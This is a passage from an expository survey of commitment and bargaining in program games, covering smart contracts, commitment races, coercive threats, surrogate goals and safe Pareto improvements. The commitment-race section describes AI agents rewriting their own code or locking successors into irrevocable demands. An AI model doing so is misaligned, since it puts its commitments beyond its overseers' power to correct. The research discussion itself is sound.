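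Designers who want an agent to do well in both trust games and zero-sum games face a conflict, because the private coin that protects a program in matching pennies also lets a trustee honour trust only half the time and still be trusted. The agent would need to show that it uses no hidden randomness in trust games while keeping it for zero-sum games.

### Contracts deployed in sequence

Chicken shows that the order of commitments can decide the outcome. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models this order. Players in its model can deploy smart contracts, which are public programs on a blockchain that act on their behalf. A player can use one to commit to an action it would otherwise never take, which makes an empty threat believable.

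The model starts from a game tree, whose branches are the moves available at each point. A contract removes some of its owner's branches, which Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach call a cut. A cut must leave at least one move at every point where the owner acts, and it must remove the same moves at points the owner cannot tell apart.

The model then treats deploying a contract as an ordinary move, added at the top of the tree with one branch for every possible cut. Each branch leads to the game that remains after that cut. Backward induction solves the enlarged game by working from the last moves to the first, assuming each player chooses what is best for it at every point. If several players have contracts, they deploy them in a fixed order, and the earlier contracts can depend on the later ones.

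Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, describe a simple game in which player 2 has a coin and can keep it or give it to player 1. Player 1 can then do nothing or trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never carry out a threat of annihilation. A contract lets player 1 remove its option of doing nothing when player 2 keeps the coin. Keeping the coin would then lead to certain annihilation, so player 2 hands it over.

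If player 2 could deploy a contract first, it could remove its option of handing over the coin. Threatening player 2 would then be pointless, and it would keep the coin. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that going first is never a disadvantage in their model, because a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing.

A single contract reproduces a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. With two contracts, the leader can announce a different response to each strategy the follower might commit to, which gives a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader can commit to cooperate only if the follower also commits to cooperate. The follower gets 2 by complying and at most 0 by refusing, so both cooperate. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because the follower sees the leader's contract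 before choosing its own.

Instead of letting one side go first, players can gradually delete their options. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that it is computationally hard in general to tell whether a sequence of deletions can lead to a good outcome. If the players can also give up particular ways of randomising, a kind of folk theorem holds and cooperation is always achievable. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this more natural for AI agents than for people, since the agents could take turns adding lines of code that rule out certain ways of randomising.

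### Games that contracts do not change

Someone designing a market or an auction may want to know whether contracts would disrupt it. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if giving each player one contract, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) calls the same property side contract resilience. A game is trivially resilient if all players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it in equilibrium.

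Resilience and safety are different properties. The coin game fails the resilience test because a contract allows extortion, while the trust game fails because a contract that rules out abuse raises both payoffs from 0 to 1. Failing the test shows that commitments would change the outcome, but the designer still has to work out who would benefit.

Checking for resilience is hard in general because there are so many possible contracts. A player with 20 two-way decisions on separate branches can leave each one open or remove either option, which gives 3²⁰ cuts, or about 3.5 billion. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single contract in a three-player game where players cannot see all earlier moves. Their proof turns an arbitrary logic circuit into a game in which the first player's contract sets the inputs to true or false and the other two players' choices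 simulate the logic gates. The first player can gain from a contract exactly when some setting of the inputs makes the output true, and no known method can efficiently determine whether such a setting exists.

With an unlimited number of players, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. For two players who see all earlier moves, an algorithm by Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach solves it in time that grows at most with the square of the size of the game tree. The algorithm works up the tree and records which outcomes the leader could force by threatening the follower with something worse.

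Landis and Schwartzbach show that resilience can depend on small details, using two escrow schemes that hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, both sides pay a deposit, and if the buyer disputes the delivery of a digital item, the scheme automatically checks whether it was the right one. A buyer who wrongly disputes loses the price and its deposit. A seller whose contract comes first can announce that it will send the item only if the buyer commits to disputing the delivery. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 5 and the deposit is 3. The buyer gets 2 (10 − 5 − 3) by complying and 0 by refusing, so it complies, even though it would get 5 in an honest sale.

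The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the attack requires a seller who will harm the buyer if doing so costs nothing. In this simplified version, a larger deposit would stop the attack because the buyer would then refuse. It would not help in the original scheme, where the seller has another way to make the threat.

The other scheme is resilient because it sends disputes to an outside arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who forces a false dispute therefore risks losing the money, which removes the seller's reason to attack.

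Adding more contracts can protect the victims only if they can commit early enough. In a three-player example from Landis and Schwartzbach, the first player threatens the second. When the third player can commit before the others, it can promise to reduce the harm if the first carries out its threat, and the threat fails. If the third player commits last, its promise comes too late to influence the others. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players have contracts is also resilient when fewer do. The earlier paper on side contracts had proved this only for a reduction from two contracts to one.

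### Taking a buyer's whole surplus

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) shows how much a single contract can be worth to a seller. In its example, a buyer walks along a boardwalk past a row of popsicle vendors. A popsicle costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to the buyer, but its value falls by a constant factor d with each further vendor the buyer walks to. The vendors set their prices, and then the buyer chooses where to buy.

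Without contracts, competition protects the buyer. If d is 0.9, the second vendor charges nothing and the first can charge at most 0.1, the value of not having to walk on. The buyer keeps 0.9. Now suppose that all players can deploy contracts, starting with the first vendor, then the other vendors in order, and finally the buyer. The first vendor deploys the following contract:

- If any other vendor commits to a price below 1, charge 0.
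- Otherwise, if the buyer commits to buying here and making a side payment of 1, charge a listed price of 0.
- Otherwise, charge 1.

A rival who undercuts the price of 1 sells nothing, because the first vendor then gives its popsicles away and the buyer has no reason to walk further. The rival also sells nothing at a price of 1, so it has no reason to undercut. Once all the rivals commit to a price of 1, the buyer gains nothing wherever it buys, so it may as well accept the first vendor's terms. The first vendor's income rises from at most 0.1 to 1, and the buyer's surplus falls from 0.9 to 0.

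The outcome looks like a price-fixing cartel, but the rivals did not agree to anything and earn nothing from it. They and the buyer are indifferent between complying and refusing, which might make the arrangement fragile. Landis and Schwartzbach argue that the first vendor could make them all strictly prefer to comply by offering the buyer a tiny discount and giving one compliant rival, drawn at random, a small share of the profit.

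The boardwalk stands for a decentralised exchange. The buyer is a trader waiting for a transaction to go through, and the vendors are the operators who process successive batches of transactions. Landis and Schwartzbach believe nobody could carry out the attack on existing blockchains, partly because the instructions available to contracts are too limited. The incentive to attack would remain if more capable contracts removed this technical obstacle.

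## Theory of bargaining and threats

Code disclosure removes doubt about what another program will do, but it doesn't settle how two players should divide a gain. Suppose two owners play the demand game over 10 units, and one submits a program that always demands 6 while the other submits one that always demands 5. Each program can read the other perfectly, but neither is written to lower its demand, so the demands exceed the total and both owners get 0. Every split that gives both players more than their security level of 0 is a program equilibrium, and the owners chose programs that would do well in different equilibria.

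Programs that give way to stubborn opponents would avoid this outcome, but they also give opponents a reason to be stubborn. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate the problem with two people whose AI assistants each choose a time for a meeting, which takes place only if both choose the same slot.

| Outcome of the scheduling game | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff |
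|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

The column player might submit a stubborn program that always chooses slot 2, or a flexible one that chooses slot 1 if the opponent's code is "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise. Suppose the row player thinks the opposing program is flexible with probability r and otherwise stubborn. The row player's expected payoff is then 3r from "always slot 1" and 1 from "always slot 2". Its expected payoff from a flexible program of its own is 1 − r, because two flexible programs each choose their owner's favourite slot and don't meet. The row player therefore does best with its stubborn program, "always slot 1", if r is above 1/3. If the column player reasons in the same way, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting never happens, because each made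 the best choice given beliefs that were wrong.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands because they start from different assumptions or reason differently when computation is limited.

### Commitment in older bargaining theory

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can strengthen their position by giving up their freedom to compromise. If a buyer proves that it cannot pay more than a certain price, the seller must accept that price or lose the sale.

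In Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), two sides announce demands at the same time, and each then learns how much it would lose by backing down. Crawford showed that rational negotiators can still reach an impasse, because each takes the chance that the other will find it easier to back down.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) models bargaining in which trying to commit has a small cost and succeeds with probability q. If q is below 1, the only outcome that survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies is for both sides to try to commit, which leads to conflict with probability q².

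For example, suppose attempts to commit succeed 90 per cent of the time. A side that commits alone takes all 10 units, and two uncommitted sides share them equally. The average payoffs, ignoring the small cost of trying, are:

| Attempting to commit | Try | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.95, 0.95 | 9.5, 0.5 |
| Refrain | 0.5, 9.5 | 5, 5 |

The choice of whether to try to commit is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by trying, whatever the other does, but when both try, their commitments collide 81 per cent of the time. Code disclosure could help, since each agent could submit a program that refrains from committing if the other's program does too. But each agent would have to read the other's program before deciding, and the other might commit in the meantime.

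### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents may want to bind themselves as soon as possible, with potentially disastrous results. His argument applies to agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. If the other side has irrevocably demanded 9 of 10 units, such an agent accepts 1, because refusing would leave it with 0. Anyone who knows this can profit by committing first.

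An agent that predicts another's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, whichever of them acts earlier in time and even if they have never exchanged a message. Learning about the other side can therefore weaken an agent's position, as it does for the predictor in chicken. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing. But each gains by committing slightly earlier than the rest, so they may end up making their most important commitments when they know least.

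Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up in conflict. Two agents might each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. If they disagree about what is fair, they may discover this only after neither can reverse its commitment.

AI agents could be more prone than people to races to commit first. Few people can bind themselves for life by deciding to, but an AI agent might do it by changing its own code. If others can read the code, they have more reason to believe the commitment. Concern for reputation restrains people who expect to deal with each other again, but it may not restrain an agent that expects a single decisive encounter.

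The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how a race to commit might end. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands are incompatible. But an opponent that sees this promise can exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer a commitment it can't withdraw.

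Clifton notes that transparency could make the problem better or worse. A country that monitors its rival closely would probably notice the rival building a doomsday device, so the two are less likely to commit without knowing what the other has done. But being watched also gives the rival a reason to build the device, because a threat can only influence a country that knows about it.

One reply to the argument is that agents can refuse to observe each other's commitments. If a driver in chicken wears a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, although two blindfolded drivers can still crash. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally relied on a similar idea, that an agent can resist influence by committing before it simulates the other. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the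 claim to say that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

An agent can also adopt a policy that gives early demands no advantage. In the demand game, it could demand 5 whatever the other side has committed to. An opponent that knows this gets 5 by demanding 5 and nothing by demanding more, so it gains nothing by committing early. Two agents can adopt this policy in either order and still get 5 each.

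Refusing to give way is a good answer to the race argument when agents know each other's policies, because the argument assumes that whoever moves second will give way. As in chicken, refusing fails against an opponent that has already committed. An agent that insists on 5 against a binding demand for 6 gets 0 instead of the 4 it could have had. Whether firmness helps therefore depends on how many opponents will take it into account, which can't be determined from theory alone.

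Another possible remedy is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. At the end of the delay, each party would confirm or withdraw its commitment, given what the others had done. This would give the two AIs time to notice that their demands add up to 120 per cent, though they might then race to confirm first.

### Fairness rules and graded refusal

A policy of insisting on a fair share works well only if both sides agree on what is fair. In the demand game, an equal split is the obvious choice because the players' positions are identical. But suppose the row player can use at most 6 of the 10 units. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, still gives each player 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 6 for the row player and 10 for the column player, so they receive 3.75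 and 6.25. If each player insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 11.25, more than the 10 available, and both get nothing.

Graded refusal makes such disagreements less damaging. An agent accepts an excessive demand just rarely enough that the other side would do better by asking for its fair share. Suppose an equal split of 10 is fair and the other side demands 6. The agent accepts with a probability p below 5/6, so the other side expects 6p, which is less than 5. With p = 0.8, the other side gets 4.8 on average and the agent gets 3.2. Both do worse than with an equal split, but much better than if the agent had refused outright.

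The same calculation works for any demand d above 5, which the agent should accept with probability below 5/d. It must commit to this policy in advance, because once the other side is bound to demand 6, the agent gets 4 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Code disclosure can show the other side that the agent will actually refuse as often as its policy says.

The sides may disagree about fairness. In the example with the two bargaining solutions, the row player thinks 5 is fair for the column player, so it accepts a demand for 6.25 less than 80 per cent of the time. If the column player considers 6.25 fair and keeps demanding it, more than a fifth of the negotiations fail. If each side thinks it deserves 8 and the other deserves 2, each accepts a demand for 8 less than a quarter of the time. In general, a demand for d fails with probability greater than 1 − f/d, where f is what the side receiving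 the demand thinks the other deserves. Small disagreements about fairness therefore cause few failures, whereas if each side always refused demands it considered unfair, even the smallest disagreement would destroy the whole gain.

Graded refusal does not remove the incentive to adopt a self-serving standard of fairness. Suppose an agent has committed to treating 8 as its own fair share and 2 as the other side's. An opponent that maximises its expected payoff can do no better than ask for 2. The agents could then race to commit to standards of fairness instead of demands. Trained agents can also end up with different standards without anyone intending it.

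### Coercive threats

When bargaining breaks down in the demand game, the players only miss out on a gain. In a coercive threat, one player says it will inflict a loss on another unless the other pays. Suppose the threatener can make the target lose 10 but would lose 1 itself by doing so, and it demands a payment of 4. Without commitment, this threat is empty, like the threat of annihilation in the coin game, because the threatener would gain nothing by carrying it out. The threatener can make the threat credible by submitting a binding program that inflicts the harm unless it receives the payment. A target that reads the program can see that the threat isn't a bluff, so it pays, losing 4 instead of 10.

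It also matters whether the threatener can read the target's program. If the target pays with probability π, the threatener expects 4π − (1 − π), or 5π − 1, so the threat is worth making only if the target pays more than a fifth of the time. A target whose program shows that it pays less often than this deters anyone who checks before committing. But if the threatener has already committed without checking, the target will usually refuse, which leads to the worst outcome, in which the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 1.

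Human institutions limit which threats people can make binding. Clifton observes that the law typically does not let someone who makes a threat publicly ask to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. Societies seem to have gained a great deal from enforceable contracts, but they have not enforced every commitment people might want to make. A system that lets AI agents bind themselves to any program would remove this safeguard.

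### Surrogate goals

A target could also try to reduce the harm that threats cause when carried out. Clifton credits Tobias Baumann with a proposal called surrogate goals, in which an agent gives itself, or a successor that will bargain for it, an additional goal unrelated to its original ones. For instance, it might strongly dislike a certain meaningless string of characters appearing in a public register. A threatener can then threaten to publish the string instead of doing real damage.

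The threatener must have a reason to choose the surrogate threat. Suppose the target gives in to either threat 30 per cent of the time, and carrying out the threat costs the threatener 1 for the original and 0.9 for the surrogate. With a demand of 4 and an original harm of 10, the average payoffs, measured by the target's original values, are:

| Threat | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | −8.20 |
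| Surrogate | 0.57 | −1.20 |

The threatener does slightly better with the surrogate, and the target does much better because publishing the string does no harm by the target's original values. The target makes the same payments as before, so the threatener loses no bargaining power.

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a target's policy concession-equivalent if the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an original one when both are equally credible and the surrogate threat is only slightly easier to carry out. If the target gave in less often to surrogate threats, threateners would go back to the original ones. If it gave in more often, or if surrogate threats were much easier to carry out, it would attract threats that nobody would otherwise make.

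The target also has to convince others that it cares about the surrogate goal. The Center argues that agents may need to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands after adopting the goal stands to lose if a threat against that goal is carried out, so it has no reason to bargain recklessly. The Center adds that developers could accidentally block surrogate goals. For example, an AI forbidden to change its values without human approval could not adopt such a goal if no human were left to ask.

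### Safe Pareto improvements through delegates

Surrogate goals leave the bargaining as it was but make the bad outcomes less harmful. Clifton describes a similar idea, taken from the political scientist Robert Powell, for two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each country, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 3. The expected payoffs from war are then 3 for the first country and 1 for the second. If they use a lottery with the same odds instead, the expected payoffs are 6 and 4. For this to work, both countries must agree on the odds and honour the result.

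A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. It is "safe" because nobody needs to predict how the bargaining will end. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army.

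| Desert game | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Yield, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other does, so both representatives raise armies. They then face the game in the upper left of the table, which is like chicken. If both make demands, war follows and each gets a payoff of −3. The countries don't know how their representatives will play this game.

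The countries can jointly instruct their representatives not to raise armies, and reward them as if each country got −3 instead of 1 when both demand the desert unarmed. The representatives then face the same payoffs as in the armed game, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country actually gets 1. The other outcomes keep their old payoffs.

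The new instructions raise each country's average payoff to 1 under either of two predictions about how the representatives would otherwise have acted. The payoff would have been 0.75 if each representative demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, and −3 if both always demanded it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such actions does not change their play. They also assume that the representatives play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The countries must also bind their representatives publicly to the new instructions, and each instruction must apply only if the other country gives a matching one. Otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5.

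A single player can sometimes bring about a safe improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource, where one robot has an incentive to steal it and the other restricts access to prevent theft. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, the second robot can allow free access, which makes both more productive. The owner also adjusts its robot's payoffs so that the robots still choose between their two projects as they would have before.

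Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such an improvement exists under their assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. Their later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), extends the approach to someone who chooses which game others will play and wants an outcome that is better for one player, or better by their own preferences, without having to predict an equilibrium.

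The Center on Long-Term Risk also credits Oesterheld with identifying a gap in the case for using these improvements. Instructions shown to be better than the default may still be worse than some other instructions. For example, a country might expect to do better still by committing its representative to demand the desert.

### Commitments that others can check afterwards

The desert scheme works only if each country can verify that the other's representative acts on the altered payoffs. That may be feasible for software with readable code, but hardly for a human negotiator. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe improvements that use only promises an observer could tell were broken from the players' actions. Courts or concern for reputation could then enforce the promises, and the players could bargain for themselves.

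In their example, two countries claim a newly navigable seaway. If both send their navies to claim the disputed part, each gets −10. If both use diplomatic announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. They could also claim the whole seaway, including each other's waters. If both do so and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. By default neither makes the larger claim, because claiming only the disputed part is better whatever the other country does.

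Before acting, the countries play a token game. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. They have already promised to follow a public lottery that depends on what they wrote.

| What they wrote | Original payoffs | Lottery | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 20% shared control of the disputed part; 40% each country takes the whole seaway | 3.2, 3.2 |
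| Only the first "navy" | 5, 0 | 2/3 the first takes the whole seaway; 1/3 the second does | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | 50% shared control of the disputed part; 50% war | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The token game is therefore the original game on a different scale, and the countries should play it in the same way. Whatever they would have done, neither ends up worse off. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last case, but their own formula gives −4, which an even lottery achieves.)

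This scheme needs the same two assumptions about play as the desert scheme, along with a trustworthy public lottery and a way to enforce its result. Enforcement could be difficult when the result requires one country to let its rival take the whole seaway, or both to go to war. But nobody has to inspect how either country makes its decisions.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study promises not to use certain actions, and find that deciding whether such promises can produce a safe improvement is NP-complete. With token games whose results can be lotteries, an efficient algorithm can answer the corresponding question. They then consider players that can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, as software agents might by disclosing their code. If all the players can do this and jointly commit to change the result, a safe improvement exists whenever the game, after the repeated removal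 of dominated actions, contains an outcome that could be replaced by another that makes some player better off and none worse off.

### Renegotiation programs and a payoff floor

Agents that can read each other's code don't need a separate token game. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose renegotiation programs, which first work out what would happen if both sides used their default programs:

- If the other program does not renegotiate, play the default.
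- If it does, and the defaults would produce a wasteful outcome, compare the improvements that the two programs propose.
- If the proposals match, carry out the improvement; otherwise play the default.

In the scheduling game, the stubborn defaults choose slots 1 and 2, and both players get 0. If both programs propose slot 3 as the fallback, both players get 1. Each program still demands its owner's favourite slot first, so offering a fallback gives up no bargaining power.

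DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never expect to lose by making their programs renegotiate, provided they are certain that opponents won't punish them for it. An opponent doesn't punish renegotiation if, when the two programs fail to agree on an improvement, its program responds as if it faced the player's default program. A player that doubts this might refuse to renegotiate, even though both players would gain if both renegotiated.

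The players may still disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule that the players share in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. In the scheduling game, suppose the assistants can also choose between slots by a joint lottery. The row player could accept every outcome that gives it at least 1 and the column player exactly 1, including its best outcome, (3, 1). The column player could accept every outcome that gives it at least 1 and the row player exactly 1, including its own best outcome, (1, 3). These sets overlap at (1, 1), so the players avoid the outcome in which both get nothing.

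This point is an example of a general floor called the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, players are always willing to use programs that guarantee everyone at least this floor. Offering the floor as a fallback is safe because the other side gets no more from it than it would by conceding completely. In the scheduling game, the column player gets 1 from the fallback and would also get 1 by agreeing to slot 1, so it can't gain by holding out.

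The floor is valuable only if conflict is worse than complete concession. In chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, an outcome is efficient if at least one driver yields, so each driver's floor is −1, much better than the −5 from a crash. In the demand game, the efficient outcomes include giving all 10 units to either player, so the floor is 0, the same as for a breakdown, and the programs that demand 6 and 5 would gain nothing from the guarantee.

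DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of renegotiation rounds, both players can still end up barely above their floors. This happens if each expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round and so makes only tiny concessions until then.

The guarantee also relies on demanding assumptions. The players must submit their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs, and be able to verify exactly how each program would respond to others. They must also be certain that opponents won't punish them for adding the fallback, and be willing to add it even if they expect no gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since identified a flaw in the procedure. Opponents have little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively, because the procedure still offers them the fallback. The Center thinks that making the offer conditional would fix this, but it has not yet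 confirmed that formally.

### Harder bargaining behind a safety net

Agents may make bolder demands if they know that conflict will do less damage. Suppose two drivers in chicken agree that whenever they would have crashed, each will get the floor payoff of −1 instead of −5. If each still drives on with probability 1/5, their average payoff rises from −0.2 to −0.04. But under the agreement, driving on is never worse than yielding. It pays the same −1 against a driver who also drives on, and 1 instead of 0 against one who yields. If both drivers adjust by always driving on, each gets −1, which is worse than the −0.2 they averaged before the agreement.

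The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if taking part does not lead the other side to demand more. One possible test, which it calls participation independence, is that an agent demands the same as it would have if the other side had stayed out. A stricter test, foreknowledge independence, is that the agent demands the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side would stay out.

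An agent can pass the first test but fail the second. It might demand 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part, but have chosen that demand only because it expected a safety net. If it had known there would be none, it might have demanded 50 per cent. Reading the submitted program can show how it responds to participants and non-participants, but not what its owner would have submitted under different expectations.

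## Theory of negotiation with private information

A seller would accept any price above 0.4 for an item, and a buyer would pay up to 0.6. Neither knows the other's limit, so the seller asks for 0.52, the buyer offers 0.48, and they miss a deal that would have given them a total gain of 0.2. In the bargaining games discussed so far, talks broke down because the players disagreed about how to divide a gain of known size. With private information, each side misstates its limit to get a better price, and sometimes no price satisfies both stated limits.

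An agent's program may contain its limit, so disclosing the code could make a deal possible by revealing that limit. But a seller who reads that the buyer would pay 0.6 can charge 0.6, which gives the buyer a reason to hide its limit.

### Why worthwhile trades fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no trading procedure can remove this problem entirely. In their model, a seller owns an item that is worth c to her and v to a single buyer. Each knows their own number but only the probabilities of the other's. If the two ranges overlap and every number in them is possible, no procedure has all four of these properties:

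- The item changes hands whenever v is greater than c.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Each side does best by reporting its number honestly.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.

The theorem also covers procedures in which players lie, because any such procedure has an equivalent one that adjusts their honest reports in the same way they would, leaving them no reason to lie. A binding agreement to follow the procedure doesn't help either if the players already know their own numbers when they decide whether to join.

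Suppose v and c are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Trading whenever v exceeds c would create an average gain of 1/6 per meeting. Under that rule, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. If it pretended that its value was slightly lower, it would gain more from each trade than a buyer who really had that lower value. To keep buyers honest, a buyer's expected gain must therefore rise with v at a rate equal to its probability of trading. The expected gain is then at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across buyers. Sellers need another 1/6. Honest and efficient trade would thus have to give the two sides a total of 1/3 per meeting, twice the gain it creates.

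The players can close this gap by giving up the least valuable trades. If they trade only when v exceeds c by at least g, the average gain is (1 − g)²(1 + 2g)/6, and the two sides together must receive an average of (1 − g)³/3 to report honestly. The gain covers this once g reaches 1/4. The players then get 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better. The rule blocks the 7 in every 16 worthwhile trades that would benefit the players least.

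A simple auction reaches this limit. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, which gives the bid of 0.48 and the ask of 0.52 in the opening example. The loss becomes negligible in markets with many buyers and sellers, so it matters most when two agents have nobody else to trade with.

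### Private information as a cause of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight. War is costly, so under broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. He argued that two mechanisms can explain why rational leaders fail to reach it. They may be unable to commit to the settlement, or they may have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it.

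*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts an example from Slantchev and Tarar. Suppose a territory is worth 1 to each of two countries, and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 doesn't know which, but thinks the chance that the army is strong is 1/4. Country 1 offers a share of the territory once, and country 2 accepts or fights. A strong country 2 accepts 0.6 or more, and a weak one accepts 0.2 or more.

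| Country 1 offers | Its payoff if country 2 is weak | Its payoff if country 2 is strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 (war) | 0.65 |

Country 1 makes the low offer and accepts a 1 in 4 chance of war. With these payoffs, it would do so whenever the probability that country 2 is strong was below 2/3. A strong country 2 could announce its strength, but a weak one would make the same announcement to get 0.6 instead of 0.2, so country 1 ignores the announcement.

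*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. In this example, the same uncertainty leads to peace three times out of four. We can therefore use the theory to identify disputes at risk of war, but not to predict which ones will end in war.

### The price of being readable

Suppose a seller has no costs and can name a single price, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who knows nothing more charges 1/2. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then gains 0.3, while one with a value of 0.4 doesn't buy. If the seller can read the value in the buyer's code, it charges exactly that value. Every worthwhile trade now takes place, but the buyer gains nothing.

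The buyer does better if it can prove a vague claim about its value, such as that it lies between 1/2 and 1, or between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on, with each range half as wide as the last. The seller's best price is then the bottom of the range, so every buyer buys and most pay less than the item is worth to them.

| What the seller learns | Seller's average payoff | Buyer's average payoff | Total |
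|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| The exact value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The range | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Being able to prove its value can also make the buyer worse off. If the seller assumes that any buyer who offers no exact proof has a value of 1, it charges that buyer 1, and the buyer gets nothing whether it stays silent or proves its value. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this kind of problem, in which whoever learns the other side's private information takes all the gain. It finds that voluntary disclosure supports virtually the same payoffs as a disclosure policy designed in advance, but that some equilibria leave the informed party worse off than if it could prove nothing. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which a party that withholds some of its evidence does as well as it could by committing to a disclosure policy.

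### When silence gives the information away

An agent can't always protect itself by saying nothing. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that silence may reveal as much as disclosure would. Suppose a country's strength is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the country can prove the true figure, and a rival offers it an amount equal to its expected strength. If the rival assumed that a silent country had the average strength of 3, countries with strengths of 4 and 5 would prove theirs. The average among silent countries would then be 2, so a country with a strength of 3 would disclose too. That would lower the average to 1.5, so a country with a strength of 2 would also disclose. Only a country with a strength of 1 would stay silent, and the rival could infer its strength from that. Economists call this process unravelling.

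Unravelling stops early if proving strength lowers a country's payoff by too much. Suppose giving proof takes 0.6 off the payoff. The country with a strength of 2 then stays silent along with the weakest, because being believed would gain it only 0.5 before that loss. Unravelling also stops if the rival isn't sure that the other side can prove anything, because a silent country may be strong but unable to prove it. In the pricing example, a buyer gains nothing by proving its exact value to a seller who will charge that value, so it has no reason to reveal the exact number.

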